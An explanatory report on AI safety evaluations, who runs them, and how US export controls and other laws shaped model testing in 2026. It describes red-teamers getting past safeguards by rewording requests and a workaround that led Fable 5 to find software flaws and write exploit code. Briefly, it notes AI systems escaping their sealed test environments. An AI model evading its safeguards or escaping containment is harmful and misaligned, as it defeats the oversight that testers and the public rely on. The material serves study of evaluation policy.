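# Where AI Safety Testing Happens and How National Law Shapes What Gets Tested

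## What AI safety testing is and why its location matters

AI safety testing uses structured trials to find out what an artificial intelligence model can do and how it tends to behave, especially where it could contribute to serious harm. Specialists call each trial an evaluation. Many evaluations test whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon, break into a computer network or make illegal images. Pre-deployment testing means evaluations that a developer runs, or lets outsiders run, before it releases a model.

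An evaluation needs a model, people to test it, materials to test it with and a record of what they found. These can be in different countries. The model may run in a data centre in Virginia while the tester sits in Toronto and the official who reads the findings works in London. The relevant laws cover exports, official secrets, personal data, dangerous substances and crime. Legislators wrote many of them with other problems in mind, but they can still determine who may run a test, where it happens and what the testers leave out.

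### Kinds of evaluation

The simplest evaluation is a question set, in which testers give the model a fixed list of questions and score its answers against a key. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of short-answer questions that test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Question sets are easy to rerun, and two teams with the same list can compare scores. But they only test knowledge, and a model that answers correctly might still be unable to guide a person through months of practical work.

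In red-teaming, which is less structured, testers deliberately try to make the model produce harmful output in order to find its weaknesses. In the biological tests that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, they hold long conversations with the model about designing a weapon and note how easily a user could get past its safeguards by rewording a request. The tester's expertise matters because someone who knows no virology cannot tell a working recipe from a plausible wrong one. Many of the leading biosecurity experts whom American companies want as testers are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries.

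Agent tasks come closer to real work. The model gets a goal and a set of tools, such as a command line and a folder of files, and works through the steps on its own inside a sealed computer environment, where its actions should do no damage. In one biological task, the model must design a pathogen's genetic sequence and draft the laboratory protocol for it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, publishes Inspect, open-source software for running evaluations. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the United States.

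An AI system can escape from the sealed environment in which it is being tested. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists such escapes among the recent incidents that have damaged public trust in AI. After an escape, the test may be running on a computer and under a country's law that the testers did not choose.

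Trials with human participants measure what people can do with the model's help. In an uplift trial, researchers give two groups of volunteers the same task, let only one group use an AI model, and compare the results. These trials come closest to testing what worries governments, which is whether the model makes a person more dangerous. They are also slow, and they are tied to a place more firmly than the other methods because the volunteers are in a particular location and laboratory tasks require a laboratory.

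### Who runs the tests, and who can insist on them

Developers test their own models and also hire private evaluators. Bloomfield and colleagues name Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights as examples from biology. A private evaluator has whatever access its client agrees to give.

Government testers are often in much the same position. The British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that AISI has more than 100 technical specialists. It has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on developers' goodwill. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also works by agreement. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier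 AI National Security Testing*, a notice of May 2026, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Although access is voluntary, developers frequently give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, may evaluate a model itself or through independent experts under *Article 92* of the Act, and a developer that refuses access risks a fine. Detailed rules from July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, extend that access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

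Britain may be moving the same way. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece critical of the amendment, reads it as a power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. On that reading, the law could cover a developer once an energy company or data centre in Britain used its model. A month after the amendment was tabled, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory powers of access as a gap in British law.

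### Where national law attaches

National law can attach to an evaluation at four points: the model, the tester, the materials and the results.

Control over the model begins with its weights, because anyone who has a copy of them can run the model anywhere. A government can restrict who receives the weights or who may use the model at all, and the United States used export controls to do this in June 2026. Most countries lack this control. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that firms headquartered in the United States and China develop the majority of the most advanced models, outside British jurisdiction.

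A tester's location and nationality both matter. The central idea in American law is the deemed export, which means that releasing controlled information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out this definition in *§ 734.13 Export* (2016). The EAR cover goods and knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The deemed export rule applies to source code and to "technology", meaning information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as a dangerous pathogen.

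*Deemed Export*, guidance from the American national laboratory SLAC, counts letting a foreign person read specifications or plans, or simply talking about them, as a release. Lawful permanent residents (green-card holders), refugees and people with asylum count as US persons rather than foreign persons, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. For everyone else, nationality can depend on which regulations apply. The EAR use the person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. The stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover military technology, consider every country where the person has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. A biologist who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen is therefore Canadian under the EAR, and both Chinese and Canadian under the ITAR.

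The law may also forbid or restrict the materials a test uses or produces, whoever runs it. A test of practical biology may need live pathogens, and a test of an image generator may produce pictures that are illegal to possess. Testing face recognition requires photographs of real people, which privacy law protects. *AI Safety Institutes*, a commentary from about 2024 on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that some national-security tests rely on secret knowledge and that only government bodies with the right authorisation may run them.

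Export controls can cover test results even when the model learned only from public sources. American export rules exempt published information, but a confidential test report is not published, and a model may combine public facts into information that no single source contains. Other countries also limit where findings may go. Telecompaper reports that the British proposals of October 2026 would restrict international information sharing under the cyber security bill to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

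### One test, from San Francisco to London

Suppose an American developer asks a Canadian virologist in San Francisco to test an unreleased model for biological risk and then sends the findings to AISI in London. Even without the June 2026 order, export law applies at several points.

1. The developer gives the virologist a login. The weights stay on its own servers, so no copy of the model crosses a border. Her immigration status already matters: with a green card she is a US person, and nothing she reads in the office is a deemed export.
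2. She has no green card, and a colleague shows her the test questions with their reference answers. One answer contains proprietary details of how to produce ricin, a plant toxin. Her reading it may be a deemed export to Canada.
3. She questions the model, and it writes out production steps that are not publicly available. The same rule may apply to what appears on her screen, although no human being wrote it.
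4. She drafts a report, and the developer forwards it to a British employee in Palo Alto. If it contains controlled details, that is a deemed export to the United Kingdom.
5. The developer sends the report to London. This is an export in the ordinary sense, a transmission out of the United States, and British law then governs what AISI may do with the document.

Under the EAR, certain biological technology can be exported to Canada and Britain without a licence, but information under the ITAR needs government authorisation in almost every case, and a first authorisation can take a month or more. Developers often want an evaluation finished within weeks. Bloomfield and colleagues expect some developers to respond by using only US persons as testers, or by testing less. They argue mainly from the text of the regulations and name no company that has done either, so the effect on actual tests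 is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

Two changes to the example separate the effect of nationality from that of place. If the virologist were an American citizen, the exports to Canada would disappear, but the one to London would remain. If the original virologist worked from Toronto, showing her the same material would be an ordinary export, so the deemed-export rule would no longer apply to her.

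### Remote access and downloadable weights

The location of the developer's San Francisco office matters more for legal questions than for the test itself. Testers can usually reach a model through an application programming interface (API), a connection over which a program sends requests to the developer's servers and receives the model's answers. A tester in London sees the same answers as one next door to the developer. The test then has no single location, and a government can employ expert testers without having the model, or even the developer, in its country.

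A model's home government can still interrupt testing done abroad, because it can ask the developer to cut off the tester's access. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "Because they're American companies". AISI had no legal power to counter the request. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that access resumed after 17 days, and on 12 October Narayan told Parliament that AISI was evaluating the latest models, including Gemini 4 Argon.

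Some tests do not work over an API. *AI Safety Institutes* warns that a thorough evaluation may need fuller access than an API gives, for instance to the model's internal workings or to a version from before its final training. For that, testers need either a copy of the weights or access inside the developer's systems. Classified tests need a secure site and people with clearance.

Testers do not need the developer's cooperation to study open-weight models, whose weights can be downloaded. Anyone with enough computing power can test such a model in any country, as often as they like, and can first remove its safeguards to see what it does without them. Nobody can withdraw access from a tester who already has a copy. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considers this a danger because open-weight models are difficult to control after release, and it notes that Chinese developers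 are producing more of them. Open weights solve only the problem of access, so a British laboratory that downloads a Chinese model must still follow British law on the pathogens it handles and the images it stores.

### Sharing, reliance and mutual recognition

Once the report from San Francisco reaches London, AISI has to decide what to do with it. Governments can accept one another's test results at three levels, and public statements about cooperation often leave the level unclear.

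Sharing results only requires one body to show another what it found, but even this is hard because findings about a model can be commercially sensitive and can touch national security. *AI Safety Institutes* adds that the institutes work under different legal mandates, since the AI Office has a legal guarantee of access that others lack, while some institutes concentrate on national security. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union announced an international network of institutes that aimed to share insights about models and their risks.

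Reliance goes further, in that a government uses another country's result as evidence but still makes its own decision. AISI might read the American report, skip the biological questions it covers, spend its own time on cyber attacks, and still reach a different view of the model's overall risk. To do that responsibly, it would need to know which version of the model the Americans tested, which safeguards were switched on, and how hard the testers tried. Shared software such as Inspect helps because a second team can rerun the same test. *AI Safety Institutes* suggests that countries might one day divide the work by region or by subject. That would require at least reliance, since a country that leaves biology to a partner has no biological results of its own.

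Mutual recognition is a commitment between countries to treat each other's test results or certificates as their own. Under such an agreement, Britain would accept a result from an approved American body without reassessing the evidence each time. This requires common standards, a way to check the testers, and an official decision that uses the result. Britain's AISI is not a regulator and makes no such decision, so there is currently no British approval that an American test report could replace.

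## US limits on who may test American models in 2026

In 2026 the US government twice restricted who could test new American models. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from all foreign nationals unless it obtained a licence, and threatened criminal penalties. In September the White House made an informal request to hold new models back from AISI.

### Voluntary review under the order of 2 June

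President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). The order gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

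Within the same 60 days, agencies had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer that joined could give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and would help officials choose partners for early access. The order expressly gives agencies no authority to require licences or advance clearance for new models.

The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), described this as a review of up to a month before public release. The order's wording puts the government's turn earlier, before that of any other trusted partner. The order does not define "trusted partner" or mention foreign governments. A foreign institute that tests models before release could plausibly count as one, and would then have to wait until the US government had finished.

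### The launch and shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

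British testers had already worked on Fable. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government, private evaluators and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total red-teaming its safeguards before launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, although Anthropic expected that someone eventually would.

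On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. The letter required the company, until further notice, to obtain an individual licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply.

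The restriction also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American users.

Under American export rules, a "foreign person" can be an organisation as well as an individual, so the letter's terms covered AISI. Without a licence, AISI could no longer use either model, even though it had helped test Fable's safeguards a few weeks before. This effect is inferred from the order's wording, and Anthropic's statements do not mention any AISI test that the shutdown cut short.

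### What had alarmed the government

Lutnick's letter gave no reason for the restriction. Anthropic traced it to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos. When it gave the same exploit task to other models, all of them could do it, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own older, less capable Haiku 4.5.

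If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order kept foreigners from using an ability they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it had tried, so others could try to repeat the comparison. Lutnick's letter included no test results to counter it.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports another American worry, that the model had reached partners too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. Better safeguards on Fable would not have addressed it.

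On 18 June four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the technical evaluations and red-team reports behind the decision, and for the names of the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who had prepared them. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to show before the department lifted the controls. They requested answers by 26 June.

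### Retesting before the controls ended

Anthropic got a partial exemption instead of a licence. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5. Foreign specialists at AISI still could not use the model, even if they had the same nationality as employees of the listed institutions.

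The letter did not mention Fable 5. On the same day, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a short list of government-approved partners. Semafor reports that European officials and other allies were frustrated by their new dependence on decisions in Washington. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes allies whose cyber capabilities suffered when the models became unavailable.

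Anthropic and CAISI carried out the retesting that preceded the full withdrawal of the controls. Over two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the Amazon report with the government and Amazon. It then trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. By Anthropic's own measurements, the new classifier stopped the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

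CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* confirms that they did so before the controls ended. According to Anthropic, the researchers agreed that both sets were "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic's post gives no scores from the tests and does not describe CAISI's methods, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new classifier improved on the old one. If the old safeguards were already that strong, the case for the June order looks weaker.

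Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June. In the announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of the models' current "diversion risks", meaning the risk that they would reach users the United States wanted to exclude. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that he acted after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks proactively and address them.

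Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Anthropic said it would give designated US agencies more early access than before to its most capable models and their safeguards, and provide staff and computing power for testing.

AISI also regained the access that the June controls had interrupted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* lists Mythos 5 among seven models that AISI tested between 25 and 28 July, and AISI (2026) has confirmed that it evaluated the model that month. Anthropic's report on a later model, Claude Opus 5, includes AISI's tests on a cyber range, a simulated company network built for practising attacks.

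### The "is-informed" letter and its legal grounds

An exporter can usually find out whether it needs a licence by checking published rules. BIS can also privately send a single company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has fairly regularly used the kind of letter Anthropic received to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. The letters about sales to China concern specific customers and often come before wider public restrictions. Anthropic's letter covered foreign nationals everywhere, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

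Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 statute behind the EAR, which allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The same section sets out a process for identifying these technologies, with consultation between agencies and public notice. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it believed it could skip the process.

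His other ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the models' reported offensive abilities give this concern some factual basis. A model that finds unknown software flaws would be useful to a foreign intelligence service.

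Section 744.22 names particular countries, though, while the letter applied to every country. Lutnick did not explain which military intelligence uses he had in mind, or why a licence requirement for Canadians and Britons was needed to prevent them. A letter limited to the countries named in the regulation would not have affected AISI's access.

### Remote access as an export

Commerce also had to treat the use of a model over the internet as an export, even though the weights stay on the provider's servers. For years BIS had told companies that such remote use fell outside its rules. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which giving a customer access to cloud software is not an export if the customer receives no controlled technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

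The deemed-export rule does not clearly fill the gap, because it requires a "release" of technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the letter, points to a 2016 BIS rule under which potential access to technology is not in itself a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A Fable user sees neither the weights nor the model's design. The essay accepts that Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights are probably in a different position. Commerce therefore had a stronger case for restricting some Anthropic engineers than for restricting testers who used the model through an API.

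Commerce could argue that enough access to a model amounts to having a copy of it. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay counters with a comparison to ordinary software, which programmers write as readable source code and convert into object code that computers run. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of recovering source code does not make sharing object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make sharing a model's answers one.

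The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that individual answers could instead count as controlled technology when they contain information necessary to make a controlled item. This resembles the example of the Canadian virologist who reads secret production steps on her screen. This approach avoids the difficulty about release, because the user clearly receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

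Commerce had few obvious alternatives. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of some advanced models, but the department announced that May that it would rescind the rule. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress, would authorise BIS to regulate remote access directly. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS lacks this power today.

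If remote access is an export, Commerce can require a licence for any test that a foreign tester such as AISI runs over an API on a controlled American model. If it is not, Commerce can still control copies of the weights, but it would need another legal basis to stop an ordinary remote test.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology start-up, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company had built its platform around Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. It asked the court to cancel the order and block its enforcement. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that the government had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

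Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored international access, Legion's own lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Shutzer warns there that businesses built on American AI still face the same threat of sudden disruption. The case produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export, and Lutnick did not concede the point. He attributed the withdrawal to a change in the risk and did not question his department's authority, so Commerce could try the same theory again.

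### Mythos 5.1 and the September request

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, again only to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays a Financial Times report that AISI had not received the model before launch, although comparable American organisations had. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from AISI before release. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release days earlier, so AISI had not lost access to American models in general.

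Anthropic did not explain the exclusion. Its launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a set of US organisations and added that the company was working with the US government to widen access. That leaves part of the question open. Mythos 5 had also returned to American organisations first, yet AISI was testing it by late July. (The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 in September but not to 5.1.)

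British officials suspected that Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes concern in Whitehall and at AISI. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports fears of a growing "protectionist" trend among American developers.

Firmer evidence of government involvement came two weeks later, on 24 September, when Politico reported the request to OpenAI and Anthropic and traced it to the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan. Politico's reporters thought Anthropic appeared to be complying and gave Mythos 5.1 as the example. This is plausible, but the model had come out more than three weeks before the report, and neither Anthropic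 nor the White House has publicly confirmed that a request caused the exclusion.

The administration's stated reason was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters story. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in government networks, and an early review gives the government time to fix them. The executive order of 2 June had also put the government ahead of other trusted partners, but it let developers decide whether to take part.

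An unnamed senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is true of GPT-6 Astra only if American agencies had finished testing it before AISI began, and the British government's account of the test does not mention that order.

British ministers avoided publicly criticising Anthropic or the White House. When the Mythos 5.1 exclusion became known, a Cabinet Office spokesperson stressed that AISI still worked closely with the company and that no country could deal with cross-border risks alone. That argument also applies to the later request, because British banks and hospitals may run the same vulnerable software as American ones, and Britain learns less about what a new model could do to them while AISI waits for the American review.

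On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, says that American developers could again give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) calls the reversal "a big win for the UK" and reports that the British government was preparing to push for tougher AI security measures and international regulation.

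The interruption is usually said to have lasted 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, but the request may have been made earlier. If the request was also the reason for the exclusion of Mythos 5.1, the disruption to AISI lasted about six weeks.

### A binding order and an informal request

Anthropic could not lawfully ignore the June letter, which imposed a licence requirement under threat of prosecution. The September request had no published legal basis or stated penalty, so OpenAI and Anthropic could have refused it, at least formally.

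In practice, refusal would have been risky. In June, Commerce had used export law to shut down Anthropic's two most advanced models within hours. That same month, OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which it called a "short-term step" towards wider release, according to Mayer Brown. A developer that hopes to launch its next model without trouble has good reason to do what officials ask. No public evidence shows that either company complied in September because it feared another export order, but the shutdown of Anthropic's models had made that threat credible.

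The informality also made the request harder to contest. Legion could sue over the June letter because it had lost a service it paid for through a formal government decision. Members of Congress could ask whether Lutnick had met the conditions in a particular statute. The September request, by contrast, involved no licence that AISI could apply for and no published text that a court could interpret. The public learned of the request from unnamed officials and of its reversal from a newspaper.

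The June order did far more damage because it took a commercial product away from users around the world, but a request about timing can be almost as serious for AISI. AISI wants to test models before release, while developers can still fix what it finds. If an American review takes up most of the time before launch, AISI may receive the model too late for its findings to change anything.

### AISI's dependence on voluntary access

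Voluntary access has worked well for most of the time since the British government set up AISI in 2023. In April 2026, for example, the institute published an evaluation of an early version of Mythos that Anthropic had given it. The model was the first to complete all 32 steps of AISI's simulated attack on a computer network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

The Mythos 5.1 exclusion led several commentators to argue that voluntary access had always been a weak basis for testing. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth", and called for mandatory independent testing. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, expected more exclusions because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. On that view, a British-led network of testing institutes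 can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. McBride considered it "unserious" to base British AI strategy on AISI for more than another two years.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was more concerned about safety than Britain's position. He called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If he is right about capacity, a rule that sends models to American testers first gives the smaller team the earliest access, and dangerous behaviour that AISI might have caught could go unnoticed until after release.

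The Next Web cautioned at the time that one withheld model might not reflect a policy, and suggested watching whether AISI received Anthropic's next frontier model before launch. The White House request soon showed that the problem went beyond one company. The reversal of that request showed that political pressure could restore access, although Britain still had no right to it.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that AISI should depend less on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry of private evaluators and to expand its research into subjects such as verifying and tracing what AI agents do. This would keep AISI useful during another interruption but would not replace early tests of the most capable models.

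The British government may be seeking a statutory power of access to models through its cyber security bill. That power would deal with a developer that refuses access by choice, but it would help less when a foreign government forbids access. If Commerce issued another letter like the one in June, a developer could face a British legal duty to provide a model and an American prohibition on doing so. It would probably obey the American order, because its staff, its servers and the threatened criminal penalties would mostly be in the United States.

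### British tests after the reversal

It is not publicly known whether AISI tested all the major American models released in October and November. The day after the reported reversal, Narayan gave Parliament the example of Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his example does not show that those two companies had resumed sharing. AISI's 23 October publication on Mythos 5 analyses tests from July. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing on 17 November, name no model that AISI received after its access returned.

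## Testing for biological weapons risk under export and laboratory law

The June 2026 export order restricted two whole models because of their cyber abilities. Biological testing raises a narrower legal problem that existed before the order and outlasted it. American export rules can require a licence before a foreign colleague may read even a single test question, answer or page of a report. If the test moves from a computer to a laboratory, a second body of law governs who may keep and handle dangerous organisms and chemicals.

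Export law mainly limits who can take part in a test and who can read its findings, while laboratory law limits which materials a trial can use and therefore which questions it can answer.

### How export rules reach prompts, answers and reports

In biology, the EAR cover proprietary information about listed pathogens and toxins. The ITAR, administered by the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC), cover agents specifically designed or modified for military purposes and the "technical data" needed to design, produce or use them. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, even an informal talk with a foreign national about how a model could help weaponise such an agent might need government authorisation.

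Both sets of rules apply regardless of who or what produced the information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can fall under the controls just as an engineer's drawing can. The article describes a test by the Law Reform Institute, where two of the three co-authors on Bloomfield's article work. With help from a specialist in ITAR classification, the institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military technology. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled technical data in at least one category.

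The institute did not try to get around the models' safeguards, so a determined user could probably have obtained more. It kept the categories secret to avoid giving anyone a guide, so outsiders cannot tell whether they included biology. Nobody built anything from the answers to check that they were correct.

A test's questions, answers and reports can contain controlled information. Engineers may also handle such information after the test, because they need to see what got through a safeguard to repair it. Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that one evaluation could need several authorisations from two agencies with different criteria and processing times.

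Just Security considers the developer the most likely "exporter" of a model's answer, since the developer decides who gets access. Civil liability for export violations is strict (it does not depend on fault), so a user's trickery would not automatically excuse the company. When a foreign red-teamer gets a model to reveal controlled information, the discovery is useful, but the developer may have made an unlicensed export.

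### Confidential results and the exemption for published information

The EAR and the ITAR both exempt information that is already public, but they define it differently. Under the EAR, a page on an open website can count as published if readers are free to pass it on. The ITAR require particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research that is ordinarily published, so they can control information that the EAR exempt.

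A model's answer may fall outside the exemption even if anyone can use the model. Just Security points out that the answer goes to one person in reply to one prompt, which is not the same as publishing it.

Developers keep the details of their evaluation reports confidential because a full account of how a model helped with a weapon would be dangerous. Confidential reports fall outside the exemption for published information, so a developer that withholds its findings for safety has more licensing to do than one that posts them online.

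Many of a model's answers will only repeat textbooks and can be shared freely, but it is difficult to know which ones. Just Security estimates that an expert usually needs hours to classify a piece of technical information, and red-teamers can generate answers much faster than that. A cautious company might treat every transcript as controlled, even though most are harmless.

### Lawful ways to share biological tests

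The simplest route is to use testers from countries in the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate export controls to stop the spread of chemical and biological weapons. The EAR require no licence to share certain biological technology with any member, including the EU states, Canada and Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this route may be enough for a developer whose foreign staff come mostly from member countries. The EAR are therefore a smaller obstacle than the article's opening examples suggest.

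Singapore helped found the international network of AI institutes in 2024 but is not in the Australia Group. To share controlled technology with testers from countries outside the group, a developer might use License Exception GOV, which covers foreign ministries, agencies and international organisations. The recipient must be working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons, and may use the information only for official purposes. The exception could therefore cover a government institute but not a virologist the developer hired privately.

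Developers can also apply to BIS or DDTC for an authorisation that lasts several years and covers repeated transfers to named people or organisations. Once it is approved, later evaluations with the same testers need no new licence. This helps developers with a regular panel of experts much more than those that find they need a particular specialist two weeks before launch.

The ITAR offer less room. They contain exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these exclude controlled information about biological agents.

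Just Security recommends that companies with foreign employees adopt a technology control plan, as American universities and defence contractors already do. Under such a plan, the company logs what staff ask its internal models, screens those who have access, trains them in export law and audits the system. The plan is especially useful before release, when a model may lack its final safeguards. It makes accidental disclosure less likely, but the company still needs any licence required for deliberate disclosure.

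The EAR forbid US persons anywhere in the world to provide a service that they know "may assist or benefit" the making of biological weapons. An American tester who gets a model to describe such work might wonder whether that counts. Bloomfield and colleagues say it should not, because testing a model for safety is very different from developing a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm this. *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, describes a related "catch-all" rule against exporting any American technology with the knowledge, which good-faith testers lack, that it would help someone develop weapons.

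American law still applies to a test moved abroad. The rule on US persons applies even when an American tester works in London. The EAR also cover re-exports, so a British tester who shows controlled American information to a colleague from a third country may need permission under American rules.

### Whether delay leads to less testing

Bloomfield and colleagues expect some developers to use only US testers, or to test less, because getting a first licence takes a month or more. They cite a paper in *Science* by researchers at institutions in the United States, Switzerland and Britain as an example of what would be lost without foreign experts. The paper exposed weaknesses in the screening of DNA orders and helped to fix them.

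The argument depends on how often a test needs a new licence. All three of those countries are in the Australia Group, and a multiyear authorisation could cover regular partners even under the ITAR. Bloomfield and colleagues themselves report that American developers regularly work with AISI on these evaluations, so the rules have not excluded all foreign testers. The argument is most convincing for ITAR material, for experts from outside the Australia Group and for anyone a developer needs at short notice.

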